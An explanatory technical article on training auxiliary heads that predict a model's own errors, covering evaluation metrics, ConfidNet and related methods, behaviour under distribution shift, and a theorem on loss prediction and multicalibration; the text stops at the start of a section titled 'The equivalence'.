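# Training a model to predict its own errors: auxiliary correctness heads and what they learn

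## What a correctness head is and how it is judged

A correctness head is a second output on a neural network that estimates whether the network's main output is right. On an image classifier that names the object in a photograph, for example, the head gives a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the name is to be right. Users can accept answers with high scores and pass the rest to a person or a slower check. Researchers study the problem under several names, including confidence estimation, failure prediction and selective classification (classification by a system that may decline to answer).

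The network whose answers are at issue is the base model. It works in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. These lists are the model's internal features; in language models researchers usually call them hidden states. The last layer turns the final list into an answer. A head takes one of the lists, h(x), computed for an input x, and turns it into a score. The simplest head multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

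c(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Researchers train the head by collecting answers from the base model, marking each one right or wrong, and adjusting w and b so that right answers tend to get higher scores. The head only needs features that differ between the model's right and wrong answers, so it can work without being able to produce the right answer.

A correctness head is worth building only where it predicts errors better than the maximum class probability, which most classifiers already compute. The last step of these classifiers, the softmax, gives each class a probability, and the classifier picks the class with the largest one. That largest value is the maximum class probability. For example, a classifier that gives a picture 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox answers "cat" with a maximum class probability of 0.5.

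The idea is older than deep learning. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, report that speech recognition researchers had worked on confidence measures for years before anyone tried them in statistical translation. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, were the first to try. They trained small neural nets to predict whether a program's suggestion for the next few words matched a human translator's text, using the translation model's own probability and measures of how hard the sentence was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better nets raised the score from 0.80 to 0.87 for the weakest of three translation models. They added less than 0.01 for the other two, whose own probabilities were better to begin with. A 2003 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University extended the work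 to whole sentences. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) published the results in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* and proposed several definitions of a correct translation, since none was obvious. For deep networks, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016; conference version 2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that maximum class probability alone picks out errors far better than chance on images and text, and it has been the usual baseline since.

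### Three ways to attach a head

To train a probe, researchers freeze the base model's weights, record its features and fit a small head, often a linear one, to them. Because a probe cannot alter the features, its success is evidence about what the base model had already computed. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 programming tasks. He fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the last word-piece of the prompt, a list of 2,560 numbers computed before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the code would work with a score of 0.881 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Prompt length explained part of this, since it scored 0.657 by itself, but the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracted from each feature whatever prompt length could linearly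 predict.

Joint training puts both outputs on one network and trains them together, typically on a weighted sum of the two losses. The features can then shift to carry more information about errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) lists SelectiveNet among the methods that learn prediction and rejection together in this way. Joint training also changes the base model's answers, so its mistakes differ from those of the model without the head, which makes the two harder to compare. The correctness labels also change during training, and errors on the training set become scarce as the model improves.

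Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for the correctness head leaves the original model's answers unchanged. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, first train a head on frozen features. They then duplicate the layers that compute those features and train the duplicate together with the head, while the original still produces the answers. This roughly doubles the computation. Because the copy learns its own features, good results are also weaker evidence about what the original features contained.

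### Labels and targets

All three schemes need correctness labels, which determine what counts as "right". The simplest source is a known answer. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) mark trivia and mathematics answers by exact match and multiple-choice answers by the option chosen. Gandrabur and Foster also used exact match, counting a suggestion as right only if the same words appeared in the reference translation, so they marked good alternative wordings as errors. That suited a tool meant to guess what one particular translator had in mind, but it would be a poor general definition of a mistranslation.

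A check against a database can instead accept wrong answers. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tests a language model's recall of the official identifiers of security weaknesses and attack techniques. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. A real identifier attached to the wrong weakness therefore passes, and a head trained on these labels learns to detect made-up identifiers rather than errors in general.

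Computer code allows a more direct check, since unit tests run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. In Di Cicco's data, 266 of the 444 first attempts failed. Free-form answers often have no such test, so researchers may use another language model to grade them. Ostmeier and colleagues used fixed matching rules to make their results reproducible, and they warn that a model judge can introduce hidden errors. A head trained on such a judge's grades could learn to reproduce its mistakes. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) applies confidence measures to the grader to find what share of its grades could be accepted without human review at a given accuracy.

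After obtaining the labels, researchers must choose the number the head should predict. The table below shows the options, using the cat, dog and fox probabilities above. The classifier answers "cat" in every row, and only the true class differs.

| True class | Right or wrong | Graded score: probability given to the true class | Size of the loss: −ln of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
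| dog | 0 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| fox | 0 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

A right-or-wrong target gives the dog and the fox the same value, but a graded score separates a near miss from a bad one. The table uses the true class probability as its score, as Corbière and colleagues do; for text, the score might be the overlap with a reference answer. The loss widens this difference and is highest for confident mistakes. It also suits outputs such as a predicted price, which are never simply right or wrong. The baseline for a head that predicts loss is the self-estimate, the expected loss that the base model's probabilities already imply (0.94 here).

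### Measures of ranking

Suppose a head scores five answers. Three are right, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3.

AUROC, the scale behind the figures so far, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) writes it as a count over pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers).

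The three correct answers and two wrong ones form 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The correct answer at 0.9 scores above both wrong ones. The correct answers at 0.7 and 0.6 each score above the wrong answer at 0.3 but below the one at 0.8. That makes 4 of 6 pairs in the right order, or 0.67. A tie counts as half a pair.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which is convenient for comparisons. But if only one answer in a hundred is wrong, even a head with a high AUROC may raise mostly false alarms. AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the class to be found, reflects these false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Flagging the five answers from the lowest score upward finds one error first, at a precision of 1, and the other fourth, at a precision of 2/4. The average of these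 two precisions is 0.75. Random flagging would give roughly 0.4, because two of the five answers are wrong.

That floor rises with the error rate, so AUPR-Error figures from different datasets are not directly comparable. On handwritten digits, where 1.7% of answers were wrong, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 and an AUPR-Error of 0.48 for maximum class probability. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs with 21% errors, the ranking was worse, with an AUROC of 0.87, but AUPR-Error rose to 0.62 because errors were more common.

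The risk-coverage curve is the measure that comes closest to how people would use a correctness head. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, taking the highest-scored first, and risk is the error rate among the accepted answers.

| Accepted so far | Coverage | Risk | Risk with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (right) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| and 0.8 (wrong) | 40% | 1/2 | 0 |
| and 0.7 (right) | 60% | 1/3 | 0 |
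| and 0.6 (right) | 80% | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| and 0.3 (wrong) | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The average risk over the five steps, a simple version of the area under the curve (AURC), is 0.30, compared with 0.13 for a perfect ordering. The bottom row is the base model's error rate, so it is the same for any head. A very accurate base model will have a low AURC even with a useless head, so Rabanser and Papernot measure the distance from the perfect ordering at each level of coverage.

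### Calibration is a separate matter

A head is calibrated if, among the answers it scores 0.7, about 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, with bigger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean score in bin b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. If a bin holds 100 answers with scores around 0.9 and 80 of them are right, its gap is 0.1. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. It also says nothing about ranking: a head that gave every answer the base model's average accuracy would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

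The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the head's score and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, so lower is better. For the five answers it is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.09) / 5, or about 0.20, and a head that always gave 0.6 would get 0.24. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of models that screen chest X-rays, notes that the Brier score combines ranking and calibration, so a better Brier score does not show which one improved.

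Scores can easily rank answers well but be badly calibrated. Dividing the five scores by 1,000 keeps every pair in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.67. But the head now gives each answer at most a 0.0009 chance of being right, when three in five are, and ECE is about 0.6. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) makes the same point with a perfect AUROC and a top confidence of 0.001. Real scores are misleading in milder ways. On the handwritten digits, the wrong answers had an average maximum class probability of 86%, which would look trustworthy on its own. They could be distinguished from the right answers only because the right answers had even higher values.

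The two faults also need different repairs. Rescaling the scores on a set of labelled answers can fix calibration, but Rabanser and Papernot show that order-preserving rescaling does not change the risk-coverage curve. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar result, with recalibration cutting ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but AURC only from 0.079 to 0.076. Better ranking requires new information about individual answers, and Rabanser and Papernot list "learned correctness heads" among the methods that can supply it. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve are therefore fairer tests of what a head has learned than calibration, which matters when someone reads the head's score as a probability.

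### Three tests of generalisation

All of these measures depend on which answers they are computed on. The least demanding test uses new examples from the same source, and even this test is essential because a head can memorise its training examples. Di Cicco's probe read 2,560 features and trained on about 355 tasks at a time, and a linear head with that many weights can usually fit 355 labels perfectly even if they are random. If the probe had only memorised errors, its AUROC would be near-perfect in training but close to 0.5 on new tasks. Di Cicco never put the same task in both the training and test sets, and made memorising harder by compressing the features and penalising large weights.

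*Grounding Probes* shows a partial case.

The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) read one language model's hidden states to detect unsupported statements in text from any source. With default settings, their AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training data than on test data. Compressing the features to 512 numbers shrank the gap to about 0.01, and a better-chosen penalty on the weights closed most of it without compression. Training a correctness head on the base model's own training examples can cause a related problem. If the base model has fitted those examples, it makes few mistakes on them, and those few may not resemble its errors on held-out data, which are the ones that matter in use.

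Testing a head on new datasets for the same task is harder than testing it on new examples from its training dataset. New examples are enough to expose a head that memorised individual errors. A new dataset can also expose one that learned patterns specific to its training data, for instance that long prompts go with failure, because its performance drops where the pattern does not hold. *TriLens* (2026) trains a probe on each of four benchmarks and tests it on all four. Its own method averaged 0.907 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.848 on the others, while an older probe, SAPLMA, went from 0.778 to 0.678.

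Results at this level vary a good deal. A probe in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) transferred in both directions between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the much harder OlympiadBench. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), detectors performed near chance outside their training data, even between similar question-answering sets. The probes in *Grounding Probes* were trained partly on summarisation but still lost 0.10 to 0.17 of AUROC on summaries from another dataset.

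The hardest test is a new task, such as mathematics for a head trained on trivia. If the head relies on patterns specific to its training task, its AUROC should fall towards 0.5, the level of guessing, or below it if a pattern reverses. Ostmeier and colleagues report that a hidden-state probe had an average AUROC of 0.868 within its own domain and 0.739 in others, which is still well above guessing. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), however, reports that linear probes generally failed to transfer, and that the weights that worked for one task pointed in a different direction from those that worked for another.

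A drop at this level is only weak evidence of memorising, though, because a network may represent errors in arithmetic differently from errors of recall. Training a fresh head on the new task helps explain the drop. If the fresh head does well on held-out examples, the features contained the necessary information, but the old head had learned to use it for only one task.

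## ConfidNet: a confidence head for image classifiers

ConfidNet is a correctness head built to fix a weakness of maximum class probability as a confidence score. A classifier picks the class with the largest probability, so that probability is fairly high even when the answer is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the scores of right and wrong answers overlap heavily. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, found much less overlap in the true class probability, the probability given to the correct class. This probability is usually low when the classifier is wrong. The correct class of a new image is unknown, so they trained a head to predict the true class probability from the classifier's features.

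### Training the head

The training has four steps.

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, then freeze it so that its answers can no longer change.
2. Run the labelled training images through it and record the probability c*(x, y) that it gives to each image's correct class y.
3. Attach five fully connected layers to the classifier's penultimate layer, ending in a sigmoid so that the output ĉ(x) lies between 0 and 1. Train only these layers, on the mean squared error:

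   L = (1/N) Σ (ĉ(x_i) − c*(x_i, y_i))²

4. Copy the layers that compute the features, and train the copy together with the head on the same loss. This step uses a lower learning rate and turns off dropout (the random disabling of units during training), so that the copy does not drift far from the original.

In use, the original classifier names the object, and the copied layers and the head produce the score. The same design works for segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel and the head gives each pixel a score.

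### What the true class probability guarantees

Suppose there are K classes with probabilities p_1 to p_K that sum to 1, and y is the correct class. Corbière and colleagues state two guarantees, both with short proofs.

If p_y is above 1/2, the prediction is right. The other classes share 1 − p_y, which is less than 1/2, so the correct class has the largest probability and the classifier picks it.

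If p_y is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong. The K probabilities average 1/K, so the largest is at least 1/K and therefore greater than p_y. The classifier picks the class with that largest probability instead of y.

When the true class probability is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, the prediction can be right or wrong. If the image shows a dog, a classifier that gives cat 0.5, dog 0.4 and fox 0.1 is wrong, while one that gives dog 0.4, cat 0.35 and fox 0.25 is right. The true class probability is 0.4 in both cases. This range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes and from 0.01 to 0.5 with a hundred. Corbière and colleagues found that few CIFAR-10 images caused any overlap between correct and incorrect predictions in this range. They suggest that this is because modern networks are overconfident. When a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, the correct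 class gets either almost all of it or almost none.

The guarantees apply to the true class probability, which can't be computed without the label. They don't apply to the head's estimate of it, so a ConfidNet score above 0.5 can still belong to a wrong answer. The score also differs from the chance of being right, because squared error pulls the head towards the average target among images it cannot tell apart. If such images were cats half the time, dogs 40% of the time and foxes 10%, the average target under the first set of probabilities above would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.42, although "cat" would be right half the time. The score therefore needs to be recalibrated before it can be read as a probability of being right.

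Dividing the true class probability by the maximum class probability removes the uncertain range, because every correct answer then has a target of exactly 1 and every wrong one a target below 1. Corbière and colleagues also tried this ratio, with mixed results.

### Gains over maximum class probability

The 2019 tests covered handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), the two CIFAR sets, and CamVid, a set of road scenes for segmentation. The table gives both measures as percentages.

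| Data and network | AUPR-Error, maximum class probability | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | AUROC, maximum class probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 | 57.37 | 97.13 | 97.83 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05 | 45.89 | 98.63 | 98.82 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.18 | 50.72 | 93.20 | 93.44 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 91.53 | 92.12 |
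| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 85.67 | 86.28 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 | 50.51 | 84.42 | 85.02 |

AUPR-Error rose by almost 20 points in the top row and by less than two on CIFAR-100, while AUROC never rose by as much as one point. The two measures can differ this much when errors are rare. Suppose a classifier gets 9,800 of 10,000 digits right, and a head scores 98 of those right answers below all 200 errors. If we pair each right answer with each error, the head misorders only 1% of the pairs, so AUROC is 99. But someone who checks the lowest scores first meets 98 false alarms before the first error, and AUPR-Error is only about 46. Scoring those 98 answers above the errors would add one point to AUROC and 54 to AUPR-Error.

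The largest gain in the table, for the one-layer digit network, is probably an overestimate. In the extended version of the work, Corbière and colleagues averaged five runs, and that network's baseline was 47.25 instead of 37.70. ConfidNet reached 59.72, a gain of about 12 points. The other gains remained, at 5.35 points on CIFAR-10 (48.37 to 53.72) and 2.25 on CIFAR-100 (71.30 to 73.55).

Fine-tuning the copied layers mattered more on the harder images. On CIFAR-100, the head on frozen features scored 71.30, the same as the average for maximum class probability, so the whole gain came from fine-tuning the copy. On digits with the convolutional network, the head on frozen features raised the score from 36.08 to 44.54, and fine-tuning added less than a point. The CIFAR-100 gain is therefore poor evidence that the original classifier's features held unused information about its errors.

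ConfidNet also beat Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random units disabled and measures how spread out the averaged probabilities are, on AUPR-Error in all six of the 2019 tests. But Monte Carlo dropout did better on a few other measures in the five-run averages. On CIFAR-100, for example, its AURC was 0.101, against 0.108 for ConfidNet.

### The shortage of errors

ConfidNet is trained on images that the classifier has already fitted. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones, so mistakes made up about one in 22 of the head's training examples, compared with about one in three in use. Some of the training mistakes are also likely to be odd or mislabelled pictures that the network could not fit, whereas many test mistakes are ordinary pictures that resemble another class.

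The obvious remedy is to train the head on images the classifier has not seen. Corbière and colleagues tried this by setting aside 10% of the training data.

| AUPR-Error | Head trained on the training set | Head trained on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 57.34 | 33.41 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
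| CIFAR-100 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid | 50.28 | 50.15 |

Held-out training did worse in five of the six tests, and in the top three rows the head trained this way performed worse than maximum class probability. Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so a small held-out set contained very few mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, for example, 54,000 training images would contain 1,080 mistakes, while 6,000 held-out images would contain only 120. A larger held-out set would contain more mistakes but leave less data to train the classifier.

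On CIFAR-100, the numbers of mistakes in the two sets are nearly equal because the classifier does so much worse on new images. Its accuracies imply roughly 2,000 mistakes among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out ones. The two heads also did about equally well, with a 0.17-point difference that is smaller than the variation between runs in the extended version. The held-out head was trained on a ninth as many images, which hints that mistakes on unseen images are more useful, but the experiment did not vary the number and the source of the mistakes separately.

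The shortage also helps to explain why true class probability was a better target than right-or-wrong labels. Under right-or-wrong labels, a cat image that the classifier gives a 0.51 probability of being a cat has the same target, 1, as one it gives 0.99. True class probability gives the two images different targets, so the head can learn what a near miss looks like from the first, even though the classifier got it right. Thousands of correctly classified images become informative in this way. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 49.94 with true class probability and 47.95 with right-or-wrong labels. On CamVid, the figures were 50.51 and 48.96.

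The results for the ratio of true class probability to maximum class probability fit this explanation. The ratio also gives all correct answers the same target, and on CIFAR-10 it scored 48.78, lower than the plain true class probability. On CamVid, where every pixel is an example and there are many errors, it scored 51.35, higher than the plain version.

On CIFAR-10, however, training on right-or-wrong labels beat maximum class probability by 2.59 points, more than half of ConfidNet's total gain, so the choice of target was not the main source of the gain. Some of the remaining two points may come from the loss function, because the comparison also replaced squared error with cross-entropy. ConfidNet is also closely related to heads that predict the loss, since the true class probability is e raised to minus the cross-entropy loss.

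### Using the classifier's training history

A classifier may get an image right at the end of training after getting it wrong for half of training. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) use this history in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*. Each time an image comes up in training, they record whether the classifier gets it right, and they define c_i as the share of times it does. On CIFAR-10, images with a high c_i show whole objects against a clear background, while those with a low c_i show parts of objects or objects with unrelated things beside them.

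Moon and colleagues then add a penalty to the classifier's loss. For two images with c_i > c_j and confidences κ_i and κ_j, it is

max(0, (c_i − c_j) − (κ_i − κ_j)).

Suppose the classifier was right 90% of the time on one image and 60% on another, and its confidences are now 0.95 and 0.85. The accuracies differ by 0.3 and the confidences by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.2. The penalty falls to zero once the confidence gap is as large as the accuracy gap. To save computation, the method compares each image only with the next one in its training batch.

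This method changes the classifier's own probabilities, without adding a head, so that maximum class probability ranks answers better. In all nine combinations of three datasets and three network designs, AUPR-Error rose, by between 0.04 and 4.63 points, and AURC fell. The main comparison does not include ConfidNet, so it does not show which approach ranks errors better. It does show that changing how the classifier trains can strengthen the usual baseline.

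In *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration*, Xing, Arık and colleagues (2019) collect the classifier's mistakes during training. They first train the classifier to place images of the same class close together in its feature space. Each class has a centre, the average of its images' features, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. The farther an image is from the centre of its correct class, the more likely the classifier is to get it wrong. Computing this distance requires the label, as with true class probability, so a small second network has to estimate it.

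At every update, the second network trains only on the images the classifier just got wrong. It outputs a spread, σ, around the image's features. Training adjusts σ so that random points drawn with that spread land near the correct centre, which takes a large spread when the centre is far away. In use, the method draws 20 such points and takes the average probability they give to the chosen class as its confidence, so a large spread lowers the confidence.

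The full method, which trains the second network only on errors, had an expected calibration error of 1.1% on CIFAR-100, against 18.9% when the second network trained on all images and 19.1% for an ordinary classifier. When the second network trains on all images, the small distances of the correctly classified ones dominate, and it underestimates the spread. On CIFAR-10, the average σ was 0.203 with all images and 0.740 with errors alone. The arrangement of the feature space also mattered, because learning from errors on an ordinary classifier only reduced the CIFAR-100 calibration error to 18.3%.

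Xing and colleagues measured calibration, not ranking, so their results are not comparable with ConfidNet's. Temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single constant, reduced the same CIFAR-100 network's calibration error to 2.5% without learning anything about individual images.

### A re-evaluation under distribution shift

The published ConfidNet results on predicting errors all used new images from the same source as the training images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested it alongside eleven other confidence scores under wider conditions. They trained convolutional networks on six datasets and ran 23 tests of four kinds:

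- new images from the same source;
- corrupted images, with 15 types of damage at five strengths;
- new sub-classes, for example apes of a breed missing from the training images;
- new classes, where every answer is wrong because the classifier has never seen the category.

The comparison ranks the scores by AURC because some of the methods change the classifier. A method can have a high AUROC partly because its classifier makes many easy-to-spot mistakes, but those mistakes worsen its AURC.

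None of the published methods beat maximum class probability across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet had a lower AURC than maximum class probability in 10 tests, a higher one in 12 and the same in one. Its average rank among the twelve scores was 6.9, against 6.7 for maximum class probability. Maximum class probability averaged over 50 dropout passes did better than both, with an average rank of 4.6.

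The table shows some of the tests, with AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better) and AUROC as a percentage. MCP stands for maximum class probability.

| Trained on | Tested on | AURC, MCP | AURC, ConfidNet | AUROC, MCP | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wild animals) | same source | 62.3 | 143 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| iWildCam | sub-class shift | 69.5 | 144 | 90.3 | 77.9 |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | same source | 10.1 | 5.04 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
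| Camelyon | sub-class shift | 143 | 132 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | same source | 70.2 | 72.7 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | new sub-classes | 230 | 232 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | same source | 5.62 | 5.32 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted images | 93.0 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers (new classes) | 429 | 427 | 95.8 | 96.3 |

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the best AUROC of all twelve scores but a worse AURC than maximum class probability, because its underlying classifier was less accurate. Jaeger and colleagues decided separately for each score whether to train the classifier with dropout, and ConfidNet's classifier was 73.3% accurate, against 75.1% for the one used with maximum class probability. For a classifier with the same 73.3% accuracy, they report an AURC of 77.4 for maximum class probability, clearly worse than ConfidNet's 72.7. The head therefore improved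 on its own classifier's probabilities, but using the more accurate classifier improved AURC more.

On iWildCam, the confidence head itself failed. On images from the same source the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 76.0% and 76.2%, yet ConfidNet came last of the twelve. It trained for only five passes through the data and three more for fine-tuning, compared with 200 and 20 on CIFAR. Short training cannot be the whole explanation, because ConfidNet achieved the best AUROC of all on Camelyon with only three passes and one more for fine-tuning.

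ConfidNet kept its small advantage in ranking under distribution shift. Its AUROC fell from 94.2 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 87.8 on corrupted ones, while the AUROC of maximum class probability fell from 93.7 to 86.5. Both also fell on new sub-classes of CIFAR-100, where ConfidNet again stayed ahead. Both scores became much less reliable, and a user who relied on either would have let through many more errors than on the original images.

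If unlabelled images from the new source are available in advance, researchers can adapt the head to them. In the extended version of their paper, Corbière and colleagues adapted a segmentation model from computer-game street scenes to real ones, using ConfidNet to choose which of the model's own labels on the real photographs were reliable enough for retraining. They also trained the head so that a second network could not tell game scenes from real ones by their confidence maps. On a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, the retrained model scored 47.6 with plain ConfidNet and 49.0 with the added training. A version of the head that also combined several image scales reached 49.9.

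### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with the same kind of layers as language models. Jaeger and colleagues did not test ConfidNet on these, but they found a rounding problem that affects any comparison with the baseline, maximum class probability. Vision transformers often give their top class a probability so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit numbers, and predictions rounded this way can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's AUROC was 94.9 with 64-bit numbers and only 85.9 with 32-bit ones. A new head could therefore appear to beat the baseline by nine points only because of rounding.

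In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) predict a large vision transformer's errors from how its answer develops through the layers. They freeze the transformer and attach a small linear classifier to each layer, trained to name the object from that layer's features. They take the raw scores, or logits, from the last few layers for the class the transformer finally chooses and its closest rivals. They add statistics such as how often the leading class changes and how early the final answer takes a lead that it keeps. Another linear classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong.

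They avoided the shortage of training errors by using validation images for the whole procedure. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their default split leaves about 8,500 images for the error predictor, and the classifier would mislabel about 1,700 of them. The table gives their AUPR-Error results as percentages.

| Score | ImageNet (20.3% errors) | CIFAR-100 (6.9% errors) | Places365 (44.5% errors) |
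|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 57.7 | 39.7 | 70.4 |
| Linear probe on hidden features | 54.2 | 30.5 | 57.4 |
| Linear classifier on the largest final logits | 61.0 | 41.6 | 72.8 |
| LogitDynamics | 64.6 | 44.3 | 72.3 |

Entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes, needs no training, yet it beat the hidden-feature probe on every dataset. A likely reason is that the top class's lead over the runner-up is a strong sign of a right answer. A linear probe cannot compute this lead from the hidden features, even though the final logits are computed from them, because the two classes involved change from image to image. Sorting the logits first lets a linear classifier compute it. ConfidNet's five layers could in principle learn to compute it too, but Beigelman and Freiman did not include ConfidNet in their comparison.

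The hidden-feature probe also lost more performance than LogitDynamics when the training and test images came from different datasets. The statistics about changes between layers helped only in that setting, where they raised AUPR-Error by an average of 1.6 points. They lowered it by an average of 1.1 points when the images came from the same dataset.

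## When a head can beat the model's own estimate: a theorem

Heads for image classifiers beat the classifier's own probabilities in some tests and lost to them in others. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) compare a head that predicts the base model's loss with the self-estimate, the loss that the model's own probabilities imply. They prove that a head can beat the self-estimate only if the probabilities are wrong for some group of inputs that the head can identify. The head then has information that could improve the probabilities.

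### The self-estimate and the true expected loss

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default. The base model gives a probability p for yes, and the outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The squared loss is (y − p)². If p is the true probability, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

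This is the self-estimate for squared loss, and anyone can compute it from p without training a head. If the real probability of yes is p*, the expected loss is instead

p*(1 − p)² + (1 − p*)p² = p(1 − p) + (p* − p)(1 − 2p).

The last term is the error in the self-estimate. It is the model's calibration error, p* − p, multiplied by a factor that depends only on p.

Suppose the model predicts a 0.8 probability of default for each borrower in a group, and 60% of them default. The self-estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the average loss is 0.16 + (−0.2)(−0.6) = 0.28. A head trained on past losses could learn to output 0.28 for this group. Anyone with the prediction of 0.8 and the head's output of 0.28 can then solve for the actual probability, 0.8 + (0.28 − 0.16)/(−0.6) = 0.6. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 would lower the average loss to 0.24.

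This correction improves the probability but doesn't change the answer, since both 0.8 and 0.6 mean "yes". The answer would change only if the real probability were below one half. A head can therefore estimate probabilities better than a model that already gives the best available answers.

At p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so training a head on squared loss would not show that the prediction is wrong. The loss is 0.25 whether or not the borrower defaults, so the self-estimate is exactly right even if 90% of the group default. Yet predicting 0.9 instead of 0.5 for that group would cut the average loss from 0.25 to 0.09. The signal is also weak when p is close to 0.5. If the model predicts 0.55 and the true default rate is 0.75, the self-estimate is off by only 0.02.

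Other losses have blind spots at other values of p, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing a model with several losses. Using right-or-wrong labels avoids most of this problem. If a system answers "yes" whenever p is above 0.5, its estimated chance of error is 1 − p and the real chance is 1 − p*. These differ by the full calibration error, however close p is to 0.5.

### Multicalibration

A calibrated model can still be wrong about particular groups if its errors cancel. Suppose it predicts a 0.8 chance of default for every borrower in two equally large groups, but 60% of one group and 100% of the other default. Overall 80% default, so the model is calibrated. A head that receives only the number 0.8 must give both groups the same score. Its best choice is their average loss, (0.28 + 0.04)/2 = 0.16, which equals the self-estimate. A head that also receives the borrowers' details could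 output 0.28 for the first group and 0.04 for the second.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a hallucination predictor with prompts grouped by topic. If medicine is one topic, multicalibration makes the predictor's scores trustworthy on average across medical questions. The guarantee covers only the chosen groups, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that the available data and computing power limit that choice.

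The formal definition replaces groups with a collection C of test functions. Each function c gives every input a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest average residual that any of them finds:

MCE(C, p) = max over c in C of | E[(y − p(x)) · c(x)] |,

where E is the average over inputs and outcomes. A function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it tests that group alone. For the group with 60% defaults, which makes up half the borrowers, the result is ½ × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.1, an error of size 0.1.

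### The equivalence

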